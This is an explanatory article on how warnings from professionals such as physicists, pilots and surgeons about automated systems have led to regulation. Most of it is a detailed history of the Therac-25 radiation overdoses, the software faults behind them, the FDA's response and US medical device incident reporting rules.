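# How warnings from frontline professionals about automation have shaped technology regulation

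## What is a frontline warning, and how can it change a rule?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, machines have taken over tasks that doctors, pilots, soldiers and judges once did, and people in those professions have often warned that the machines were dangerous, unreliable or unfair. Hospital physicists traced overdoses to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Pilots fought over how many people an airliner's cockpit needs and complained about how its computers behaved. War surgeons campaigned against landmines. There are now similar disputes about weapons that select their own targets, software that scores criminal defendants, medical AI, and AI companies, where some of the warnings come from employees. A few of these warnings led to laws or treaties, but many led only to a guideline or a letter of reassurance, or to nothing.

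### Frontline professionals and automation

A frontline professional, such as a pilot, nurse, soldier, engineer or judge, is someone whose job is to operate, build or supervise a technology, or to treat its effects. Safety researchers have an older pair of terms that partly overlaps with this definition. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) places pilots, physicians, nurses and power plant operators at the "sharp end" of a hazardous system, in direct contact with the process. Managers, designers, suppliers and regulators are at the "blunt end", where they set the resources and constraints under which everyone else works. This puts an engineer who builds a system at the blunt end, but the wider definition used here includes engineers because they also have first-hand knowledge of the technology, though it differs from an operator's.

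Automation means a machine or program carrying out an action or judgement that a person would otherwise carry out at that moment. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard, describes it in nearly the same way, as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. The words "at that moment" matter because people still write the program and switch it on, but they don't make the judgement when it is needed.

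This is why a landmine qualifies, although it has no computer in it. A soldier with a rifle looks at a figure on the path and decides whether to shoot, but a soldier who buries a mine leaves that decision to a pressure plate or a tripwire. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors pick up heat, movement or weight, and it fires when the signal matches a general "target profile". This doesn't require AI, and the ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A mine's target profile is anything heavy enough to set it off, which may be a child. Davison's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the victim, rather than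 the user, as the one who pulls the trigger.

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, in a passage the ICRC quotes, describes a mine as a munition that explodes at the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or a vehicle". An antipersonnel mine is the kind that a person sets off. The definition of automation includes devices as simple as a mousetrap, but not a charge that a soldier fires by hand while watching the road.

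### What the frontline can and cannot see

A warning is a statement that a system is dangerous, unreliable or unfair, made to somebody who could act on it. An advance warning comes before the system has caused known serious harm, so it has to rest on reasoning, tests or near misses. A warning after harm rests on an injury, crash or error. An advance warning may still follow harm that nobody has traced to the system, such as an injury in another city.

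Frontline professionals see a system in everyday use, so they notice odd messages, faults that clear themselves, and mistakes that a colleague caught in time. Designers test the conditions they have thought of, and regulators depend heavily on what manufacturers submit. The FAA standard is meant to close part of this gap by requiring tests with representative users in a realistic setting before a system goes into service. Daily use still reveals problems that the tests missed. A therapist at one Therac-25 clinic reported that on some days the machine averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions, according to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the main published investigation of the accidents.

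People who see a signal every day can also stop recognising it as a warning. The same sidebar includes testimony from an operator involved in one of the overdoses, who had become insensitive to malfunction messages because most of them had nothing to do with patient safety.

Frontline workers cannot see some things at all. A nurse cannot read a machine's source code or see what happened at another hospital, and the people who know may not tell her. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that when hospital staff asked the manufacturer about a patient's strange burn, it told them there had been no similar cases, although there had been two at other hospitals. Accident rates are even harder to see. A pilot who has had two bad scares in a new aircraft cannot tell from the cockpit whether it is more dangerous than the one it replaced, because that requires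 a count of accidents and flights for both fleets. Automation can introduce a new kind of accident while lowering the total. First-hand testimony is therefore strong evidence that a failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

Operators also start at a disadvantage when they blame the machine. Cook and Woods cited surveys that attributed between 70% and 82% of anaesthetic incidents to the human element, and an aviation survey that attributed more than 70% to the crew. They distrusted such figures because investigators assign the error afterwards, knowing the outcome, and the label identifies "a symptom, not a cause". But a manager who accepts the figures will hear a complaint about the equipment as an excuse. Cook and Woods observed that the conventional remedy for unreliable people is stricter procedure and more automation.

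### Safety, fairness and jobs

There are at least three kinds of warning about automation. A safety warning is that a system will injure people, which accident reports or tests can confirm. A fairness warning is that the system will treat some people worse than others or deny them a proper hearing, and the evidence is usually a comparison of error rates between groups. A jobs warning is about employment, pay and control over the work.

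Legislators who hear only about job losses tend to address only job losses. In October 1955, a subcommittee of the US Congress held nine days of hearings on automation. *Lessons From 1955* (Frazier, 2025) recommends those hearings as a model for AI policy. The members called for a growing economy and for retraining, and wanted employers to bear the human costs of displacement. The recommendations Frazier describes do not address whether the machines worked.

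In practice, professionals raise several fears together. Nurses who object to software that decides which patients need watching, for example, may say that it misses deteriorating patients, that it misses more of them among people who speak little English, and that the hospital means to use it to cut the night shift. All three claims can be true. Frazier himself criticises some unions for fighting automated trucking by insisting on "outdated regulations" that require a human to perform certain tasks. Such a rule protects both the people the task keeps safe and the people who earn a living from it, so opponents can always call it job protection while defenders call it a safety measure. The nurses' interest in keeping their jobs is a reason to check their evidence more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the software misses patients.

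### From warning to rule

A binding rule is a law, treaty, regulation, certification requirement or regulator's order that people must obey. A non-binding response is guidance, a caution, a voluntary fix or a promise that nobody can enforce.

The history of recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing together genes from different organisms, did not involve automation, but it shows how one warning drew first the weaker kind of response and then the stronger. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, retells it. In the mid-1970s, biologists who feared that the technique might create dangerous microbes asked their colleagues to pause some experiments. Many did, though nobody could have forced them to. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' proposals into guidelines for the researchers it funded. Then the city of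 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held months of public meetings, and in February 1977 its council passed an ordinance governing such work within the city. By then physicians, officials and residents had all helped shape the rules. The essay concludes that self-policing by experts is "never enough". Three historical cases are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but in this one the binding rule did need people from outside the laboratory.

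Warnings about automation can lead to a binding rule by seven main routes. The most direct is a regulator's order, in which an agency with legal power over a product tells its maker to repair it, recall it or stop selling it. A few well-documented reports may be enough to prompt an order. Another route is certification, which comes earlier in a product's life, when a regulator examines the design and formally finds that it meets the safety rules and may be used. Aviation authorities set an airliner's crew complement, the number of people required in the cockpit, during certification, so pilots have a chance to object before the aircraft carries passengers.

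An accident inquiry begins only after harm has occurred. Investigators can gather evidence that no single pilot or nurse could get, but they can usually only recommend changes, and it is up to a regulator or legislature to act on them. Some harms never lead to an inquiry. Leveson noted that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so she had to piece together what happened from lawsuits, depositions and government files.

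Legislation can cover a whole industry if enough legislators agree on it, while a court ruling needs only a case and a judge but can apply narrowly. After a judge refused to admit a polygraph result in the 1922 murder trial of James Frye, a federal court held that scientific evidence must come from methods generally accepted among scientists, and the polygraph failed that test. The ruling did not restrict employers. In 1983 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that employers outside the federal government gave more than a million polygraph tests a year when hiring, according to the same Issues in Science and Technology essay.

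Treaties bind only the states that join them, and states can adopt them before or after harm occurs. The ICRC recounts that states first restricted mines, and banned antipersonnel mines completely only after seeing what they did to civilians. States prohibited blinding lasers before armies had widely developed or used them.

Collective bargaining differs from the other routes because it produces a contract. The Writers Guild of America ended its 2023 strike with a settlement that, in Frazier's summary, sets terms for the use of AI in writing and protects writers' pay and creative control. Such a contract covers only the employers and workers who are party to it, but a union can enforce it, which makes it much closer to a binding rule than to a promise.

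### Testing for influence

When a rule follows a warning, the warning may have had nothing to do with it. Political scientists who study lobbying have struggled with this for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal link between what somebody wants and what decision-makers decide, and compares the usual ways of detecting it. Researchers who trace a decision step by step tend to find too little influence, because important conversations leave no documents and a gap in the file looks like proof that nothing happened. Researchers who check whether a group got what it wanted tend to find too much. Asking the participants is simple but unreliable, since lobbyists may exaggerate to impress their members or play down their power so as not to provoke opponents. Dür's advice is to combine methods. Four questions do that for a frontline warning:

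- Did the warning come before the rule?
- Does the rule contain what the warning asked for?
- Do the rule-makers' own records cite it?
- Would the rule probably have come anyway?

If the answer on timing is "no", any claim of influence fails. The other answers need more care. On content, small technical gains count as influence. Dür describes an oil companies' forum that succeeded in preventing a European compensation fund for oil pollution. A case study nevertheless judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagreed, and for machinery his view seems right, since a technical change may be all that a physicist or pilot asked for. A warning that failed to win the change it sought may also have prevented a worse outcome.

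A match in content between a warning and a rule proves little by itself, though. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) analysed a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when their organisations hardly lobbied. These are self-reports, but they fit the suspicion that governments look after some interests without being asked.

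Citation in the records is better evidence, because it shows that the information was received. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, set a similar or slightly higher standard, under which campaigners have influence when they intentionally pass on information that changes how negotiators behave. They also tell researchers to control for over-determination, where several causes were each sufficient to produce the result. That is why one of the four questions is whether the rule would have been made without the warning. It is the hardest of the four, and the answer is always a judgement about events that did not happen.

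In an invented example, nurses write to a regulator in March about a pump that sets drug doses automatically, asking that it wait for a nurse's approval before giving any dose above a fixed limit. In July a patient abroad dies of an overdose from the same pump, and that country's regulator orders an approval step. In October the first regulator orders one too, quoting the nurses' letter in its explanation and adopting the exact limit they proposed. The timing, the matching limit and the quotation all suggest that the letter influenced the order. But the regulator would probably have ordered some kind of change after the death anyway, so it is fair to conclude that the nurses shaped the rule without causing it.

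### Influential or right

The four questions do not cover whether the pump was dangerous. A warning's correctness does not determine whether it changes the law. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) calls it a false negative when early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action, and a false positive when a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later turned out to be unnecessary.

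False positives have proved hard to find. The editors of the European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, invited industry representatives to send in examples and received none that were suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* later reviewed 88 alleged cases and accepted only four as genuine. These figures don't show that warnings are nearly always right. The review covered only cases that somebody had already called false alarms, and it classed some of those it didn't accept as "the jury is still out". It would also have missed mistaken warnings that every government ignored, because they would have produced no regulation for anyone to complain about.

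Advance warnings are especially hard to assess, because a rule that works prevents the harm that would have confirmed them. Nobody can count the soldiers who kept their sight because of the ban on blinding lasers. A warning may also be right about the danger but wrong about the cause or the remedy, as when an operator correctly reports that a machine burns patients but blames the wiring for a software fault.

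## How did hospital physicists get the Therac-25 radiation machine fixed?

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman who had undergone breast cancer surgery received what was meant to be a routine dose of electrons near her collarbone from a Therac-25 at the Kennestone oncology centre in Marietta, Georgia. When the beam came on, she felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this wasn't possible. Tim Still, the centre's medical physicist, whose job included checking that its machines delivered the right dose, phoned the manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). According to Leveson and Turner, he asked whether the machine could run in electron mode without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not.

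About two weeks after the treatment, Still saw a matching red patch on the woman's back, as though the burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), when a typical treatment is about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews with the physicists, reports that Still stayed late one night and fired the beam into water and air, changing one part of the prescription at a time. Each time, the safety system shut the beam off. Although he had not reproduced the fault, he told colleagues and a professional organisation about the injury. He says AECL then telephoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. AECL refused to give Rose interviews, so the account of the call comes only from Still.

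He had no proof, because the printout that would have recorded the treatment was switched off that day. AECL didn't investigate even after the patient sued in November 1985, and its quality assurance manager later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, only that Still had asked "some rather odd questions". As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the FDA did not learn of the accident until 1986. US law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

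### A machine that relied on its software

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets swept across the treatment area to spread the dose. It treated deeper tumours with X-rays, which required an electron beam with about 100 times the current. The electrons struck a target that converted them to X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-ray beam and absorbed much of it.

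A turntable carried the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into the beam's path. It also had a "field light" position, where a mirror and an ordinary lamp let the operator aim before treatment. The beam was never supposed to fire in this position. The main hazard was that the machine might fire the beam at the high current used for X-rays when the target and filter were not in its path.

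On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. An interlock physically prevents a machine from operating in a dangerous state, regardless of what its software commands. AECL left many of these protections off the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, building on routines from older models. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

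The FDA had not formally approved the design. AECL only had to notify the agency before selling the machine and show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. Hospitals installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

### Hamilton, Yakima and the "five orders of magnitude"

Seven weeks after the Kennestone accident, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, which was standard practice, and pressed it again each time the machine stopped, until it locked after the fifth pause. The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads to the hip.

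This time AECL sent an engineer. He could not reproduce the failure, but the company suspected one of the three switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. It redesigned the system so the computer could still read the position correctly if any one switch failed. Then it told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its final report to the FDA, AECL conceded that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident".

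Leveson and Turner could only guess how AECL had arrived at the figure. If a switch fails about once in 100,000 operations, and an accident now requires a second independent failure of the same kind, multiplying the two probabilities makes an accident 100,000 times less likely. But that calculation covers only the switches, not the software, and AECL had never established that a switch caused the accident. A physicist who received the letter could not see any of this and would naturally assume the figure applied to the whole machine.

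In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended that a device separate from the computer, such as a potentiometer (a simple electrical sensor), verify the turntable's position. Gordon Symonds, of Canada's federal Radiation Protection Bureau, analysed the whole design. In November the bureau told AECL that, to comply with Canadian law, it had to make the machine stop completely after a dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could not continue by pressing "P". It also asked for an independent turntable interlock. AECL reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three but did not install an interlock. Symonds told Leveson and Turner that the bureau would eventually have forced the company to comply, but its demands were still pending when the next patients died.

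In December 1985 a woman at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, in Washington State, developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that held blocks in the beam, but somebody had already thrown them away. She slept with a heating pad, so the staff X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. At the end of January they wrote to AECL. The company replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury, along with the false assurance that there had been no similar cases. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

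Yakima's physicist later explained that the staff had accepted this because AECL had modified their machine in September, and after such an improvement "we did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". Because of the safety figure, people who were already investigating a real overdose stopped suspecting the machine. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in 30 years, somebody had used a calculated probability to convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. She was looking only at accidents, so this can't show how often such calculations are sound, but it suggests that people can trust them over direct evidence of an injury, as the staff did at Yakima.

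### Malfunction 54

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other values, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also displayed a dose of 6 units of radiation, out of the 202 she had requested.

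The manual did not explain the message. A sheet on the side of the machine called it a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. AECL had expected only its own developers to use these messages, according to *Medical Devices*, a later version of Leveson and Turner's account. Neither the video monitor nor the intercom for the treatment room was working when the operator pressed "P". The patient had just felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. He died five months later.

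Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, says he asked AECL's staff about other overexposures and they told him they knew of none. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm ruled that out. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April.

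Four days later, the same operator corrected the same mistake for another patient, who was being treated for skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again, and the patient died three weeks later. Immediately after the malfunction, Hager took the machine out of service and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Rose describes them staying at the console that Friday long after their colleagues had gone home, entering the prescription over and over. They eventually found that the error depended on how fast she made the correction.

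Hager practised until he could produce the message at will, and then measured the dose. His first reading was 804 rads, but he realised his detector had reached its limit. After adjusting his equipment, he found that the dose was above 4,000 rads. The next day an AECL engineer called to say he could not reproduce the error, and Hager told him to type faster. Hager spent the weekend on the phone explaining his findings, according to a chronology by Computing Cases, a teaching website. AECL then produced a similar fault on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads at the centre of the beam.

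### How a quick correction caused an overdose

The Therac-25's software ran several tasks at the same time, and they passed information to one another through shared variables. The Tyler overdoses happened when two of these tasks acted on different versions of the prescription:

1. The operator types "x", fills in the remaining values and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software marks data entry as complete.
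2. The data-entry routine reads the mode, loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins setting the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds the operator moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The routine is supposed to look for edits while it waits, but it does so only while a particular flag is on, and the software clears that flag at the end of the first of several short delays. It misses any later edit.
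4. A separate task reads the corrected letter and moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finishes with the magnets, finds data entry marked as complete, and hands over to the next phase without reading the mode again.

The screen and the turntable were now both set for electrons, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. The patient received a concentrated beam at far too high a current. AECL had not designed the machine's radiation detectors for such intensity, so they saturated and gave a low reading, and the operator saw an underdose. Practised operators were the most likely to trigger the fault, because beginners rarely typed quickly enough.

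Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, heard about Tyler and wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem, since the two machines shared some software. At first he could not reproduce it. But the centre used his machine for teaching, and he had noticed that its fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, then not at all for months. New students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After two months of experiments, Borger showed that the same bug caused certain editing sequences to blow the fuses. He told the FDA, which informed other Therac-20 users.

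Nobody had been hurt in Chicago, because the Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, since the same bug that blew fuses on the Therac-20 killed two patients on the Therac-25, which lacked that hardware protection. Borger's finding was better evidence about the design than anything from Tyler alone because it showed that an interlock could make a software error harmless even when nobody knew about the error.

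### What Hager had that Still did not

Still and Hager both contacted AECL promptly, and AECL told both that an overdose was impossible. After the first Tyler accident, Hager had a badly injured patient and a machine that passed every test, much as Still had the previous June.

The second accident at Tyler gave the hospital's physicist a pattern. The same operator had made the same correction and seen the same error message both times, and she could describe every keystroke. At Kennestone, Still had only one accident to study and no printout. He had asked the right question about an unspread electron beam and had tried to recreate the accident by varying the prescription, but he had no reason to vary the typing speed. It isn't certain that the same fault caused the Kennestone accident. AECL's quality control manager later testified that in 1985 the company had found a "cursor up" problem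 in the machine's service mode at Kennestone and one other clinic, and thought it had fixed it. Leveson and Turner could not establish whether this problem was connected to the Tyler accidents.

Once Hager could cause an overdose on demand, AECL could no longer say that overdoses were impossible. Its engineers could check his claim on their own equipment instead of having to trust his judgement or the patient's account.

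The FDA also no longer depended on the manufacturer for news, because the Texas health department had reported the Tyler accidents to it. Rose writes that the FDA's investigation began after the first of them. The agency would probably have acted without Hager, but it would have had much less idea of what to order.

### One bug at a time

On 15 April 1986 AECL filed an accident report with the FDA and wrote to every hospital with a Therac-25. The letter told them to disable the up-arrow key by removing its cap and securing the switch underneath with electrical tape, but it didn't mention any overdose. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective under US radiation safety law. It rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard, and issued a binding order for AECL to produce a new notice and a corrective action plan for its approval. Hospitals kept treating patients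 with the machine in the meantime. Symonds told Rose that forbidding its use would have meant telling patients they couldn't have their treatment.

Most of the six items in AECL's first plan, in June, concerned the software, but one added a circuit, independent of the computer, that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The FDA spent the rest of the year asking for details. When it requested a test plan for the software, AECL replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". In December the FDA insisted that faults in dose measurement must stop treatment completely. The Canadian bureau had asked for nearly the same thing thirteen months earlier, and AECL now agreed.

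The manufacturer had not yet installed the changes when, on 17 January 1987, the machine at Yakima overdosed a second patient there. He was due to receive 86 rads in total and got an estimated 8,000 to 10,000. His burn had the same stripes as one from a year earlier, which the hospital had attributed to an unknown cause. The operator had accidentally left a piece of film under him, and the hospital's physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the field-light position. The two films appeared to match, which suggested that the beam had fired at the mirror used in that position.

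After a week of checking the hardware, AECL found a software fault unrelated to the one at Tyler. During setup, the software ran a routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter each time. The software checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. But the counter was stored in one byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the turntable in the wrong place. AECL fixed the fault by setting the counter to a constant non-zero value instead of adding to it.

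Rose blames this fault for both the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought it was probably responsible for Hamilton. Leveson and Turner conclude that nobody can know. That seems right given how little evidence survived, though the matching stripes make the connection with the earlier Yakima burn plausible.

After the new accident, the FDA no longer considered it enough to correct each bug as it came to light. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced there were no other dangerous errors. On 10 February the FDA told AECL that its plan was insufficient without a hardware interlock on the turntable, and asked it to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The Canadian government issued a similar instruction.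 The recommendation lasted until August and allowed exceptions for patients whose need outweighed the risk.

### What the users won

By then the physicists had formed a user group, in the summer of 1986, at the annual meeting of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, where everyone present complained about how little AECL had told them. Some had added safeguards without waiting for the company. Vancouver had installed its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. Before treating any patients with the machine, Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto had fitted a monitor to cut off excessive pulses. In the group's first newsletter, Still asked whether the machine's safety relied "too much on the software interlock routines".

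In March 1987 the users met AECL in Toronto. Canadian and American regulators attended, and lawyers accompanied some of the physicists. According to Rose, the users passed a resolution that the machine needed a hardware fix whatever AECL did to the software. David Judd, the physicist from Yakima, recalled that the Canadians wanted the machines running again quickly, while the Americans wanted more changes. Symonds nevertheless said that the users, regulators and manufacturer reached a consensus in one day.

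Rose writes that AECL arrived with nothing but software changes. The documents that Leveson and Turner collected point the other way, since AECL had announced three hardware changes on 3 February after discussions with the FDA and the user group. Their account also records what became of the main requests that users made before and at the Toronto meeting:

| What users asked for | What AECL did |
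|---|---|
| A check on the turntable's position that did not depend on the computer | Added a potentiometer and blocked the beam in unsafe positions |
| Hardware to stop the beam after one excessive pulse | Added it |
| A fixed radiation detector to monitor the dose in each pulse | Made it optional; Yakima and Halifax chose to have it |
| A push-button switch for selecting mode and energy | Postponed it |
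| Better checks on data loaded from tape | Postponed them |
| A printed audit trail to help diagnose faults | Refused, citing lack of memory |
| Access to the source code | Refused |
| An independent evaluation of the software | Said that it "might not be possible" |

AECL's representative did tell the meeting that two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not give their names.

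The FDA approved the plan on 26 May, subject to test results and an independent safety analysis, and rated the action a Class I recall, the category for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. It had rated the recall after Hamilton Class II, which covers reversible injuries or a remote chance of serious harm. The Therac-25 entry in *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases*, a 1989 report by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, lists two software defects as the cause but doesn't mention the missing interlocks, which Borger's fuses had shown to be the more important failure.

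AECL issued its final version of the plan in July. That autumn Judd and an AECL representative tried to cause an accident with the repaired machine at Yakima. They disconnected the safety mechanisms one by one, reactivated the up-arrow key and reloaded the old software. Rose reports that the monitor measuring each pulse still shut off the beam. She found that hospitals had used the repaired machines without an accident up to 1994. Tyler's staff had refused to use theirs again and sent it back for a refund.

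Leveson and Turner call the process "user driven". Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. AECL complained that their article gave it too little credit for reacting quickly, but declined to point to a specific error. The dates support Leveson and Turner. The Hamilton clinic's consultant had asked for an independent check on the turntable seventeen months before AECL agreed to one, and Hager found the cause of the Tyler accidents before the company did. The users' influence on the FDA is harder to establish. In its February letter, the agency justified the interlock by citing the accidents and the faults they had exposed, so it might have demanded one after the second Yakima overdose even if no user group had existed.

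The requests that AECL refused were reasonable too. Late in the approval process, an FDA reviewer noticed that the company's test data appeared to prove that its fix for the editing fault did not work. AECL replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. AECL then hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code for the safety analysis that the FDA required. He found no path that would cause an error in the functions controlling beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was so complex and his time so limited that he could not express much confidence in them. AECL decided to fit both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The users, who had asked for an outside review, never got to choose the reviewer or see the code.

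Alan Rawlinson, a physicist at Princess Margaret who had helped to organise the Toronto meeting, proposed in May 1987 that an independent panel should analyse the safety of every new type of accelerator before hospitals in a region could use it. The FDA's orders on the Therac-25 covered one model that was already in service. According to Rose, the agency later required documentation of the software in new medical devices, but Leveson judged in 2017 that its follow-through had been weak. She wrote that, with accelerators, it emphasised reporting accidents more than preventing them.

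## Do reporting systems turn complaints from staff into early warnings?

An incident reporting system gives users or manufacturers a permanent way to tell an authority about failures and near misses. With a good system, Tim Still would not have had to rely on a phone call to the Therac-25's manufacturer, and the staff at Yakima could have learned that patients in Georgia and Ontario had similar burns. American medicine and aviation both built such systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Hospitals hardly used theirs, but pilots and other aviation workers now send NASA more than 10,000 reports a month.

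### Where the hospitals' complaints went

Since December 1984, manufacturers of medical devices have had to tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. The rule works only if manufacturers hear about the problem. In a 1986 study, *Medical Devices*, GAO examined whether they did.

GAO sent questionnaires to a nationally representative sample of 2,038 community hospitals, and 1,651 replied. It asked staff about significant problems in 1984 with one of ten devices, including heart valves, infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines. If staff had reported a problem to an organisation outside the hospital, GAO contacted that organisation, then whoever it had told, and so on until the report reached the FDA or went no further. An expert panel had picked troublesome devices to give GAO plenty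 of complaints to follow, so the study can't show how often devices fail in general.

Scaling the survey results up to all such hospitals gives an estimated 1,175 problems. According to GAO's 1987 testimony, *Medical Devices*, hospitals reported 593 of them, about 51%, to someone outside the hospital. Only 12% of the incidents appeared in manufacturers' central files, and less than 1% in the FDA's.

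Staff made 83% of their reports outside the hospital orally, and more than half of those meant for a manufacturer went only to a regional office. They reported devices under a warranty or service agreement at almost twice the rate of others, which suggests that many of them wanted a repair rather than to warn anyone. The usual response was a repair or replacement, which solved the problem for one hospital but left others with the same device. Problems that injured a patient were less likely to be reported outside the hospital than those that didn't, and the one death in the study went unreported. More than half the staff did not know they could report to the FDA.

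The 1984 rule brought in more reports. The FDA received about 18,000 a year in the rule's first three years, up from about 2,500 a year under voluntary reporting, according to a February 1989 report in the *Medical Devices* series. But that November, GAO's *Medical Devices* testimony concluded that the rule had not given the FDA early warning. In any given year, only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so. GAO's *Underreporting Home Apnea Monitor Problems* noted in 1990 that FDA inspectors had also found deaths and serious injuries that manufacturers had recorded in their files but not reported.

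### What Congress required of hospitals

The *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* extended the duty to hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres. If information reasonably suggested that a device had probably contributed to a patient's death, the facility had ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. It had to report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it didn't know who the manufacturer was. It also had to send the FDA a twice-yearly summary of its reports.

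Congress tried to make reporting less frightening. Private litigants could not use a report in a civil case unless whoever made it knew it was false. The FDA could reveal the facility's identity only in limited circumstances, but it was allowed to tell the manufacturer.

Even under the Act, the FDA might have learned of some of the Therac-25's first injuries late or not at all. The woman at Kennestone survived her overdose, so her hospital would have had to report the injury to the manufacturer, AECL, which had already told the hospital's physicist that such an overdose was impossible. The FDA would have heard from the hospital only in a half-yearly summary. AECL had persuaded the staff at Yakima that the machine was not to blame, so that hospital might reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report.

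The reporting duty also fell on institutions rather than physicians' own offices. In June 2016, members of Congress introduced a bill that would require doctors to report device flaws to the FDA, according to *New Law Could Help Protect Patients From Devastating Medical Device Failures* (Lorenzetti, 2016).

### Did the Therac-25 lead to the Act?

There is only weak evidence that the physicists deserve some of the credit for the Act, although Congress passed it less than four years after the last Therac-25 overdose. GAO's hospital study covered problems from 1984, the year before the first known overdose, and none of its ten devices was a radiation machine. GAO presented the results to a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 1987. By July 1988 Congress was considering a bill that would have increased reporting by hospitals, as another report in the *Medical Devices*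 series shows. The bill that became the Act also went through the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LIMSWiki's *Safe Medical Device Amendments of 1990*.

While that bill was pending, the committee's investigators were focusing on a heart valve made by Shiley. They accused Shiley of failing to report some critical early failures to the FDA, and the FDA of ignoring warnings from its own district office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irvine Firm, FDA Assailed Over Faulty Heart Valves* (1990). Shiley denied withholding anything.

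The Therac-25 accidents seem to have prompted a congressional inquiry too, but in a different committee. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Study Exposes Bad Software* (1989), the House science committee began studying software in 1986 after a faulty program in a radiation therapy machine killed four patients. The newspaper doesn't name the machine, but it was almost certainly the Therac-25. The committee's report mainly criticised how the government buys software. Leveson and Turner wrote that the FDA had moved to improve its reporting system since the accidents, but that doesn't show that the accidents caused the change. The accidents may have added to the general pressure on Congress, but GAO's figures are more directly connected to the new duty because they exposed the gap it was supposed to fill.

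### More reports, but little warning

The Act required hospitals to start reporting in November 1991, whether or not the FDA had finished its regulations. In *New Law Requires Hospitals to Report Device-Related Injuries and Deaths*, Cooper (1991) warned that the law contained many ambiguities for those regulations to settle. The FDA did not publish the final hospital regulations until December 1995.

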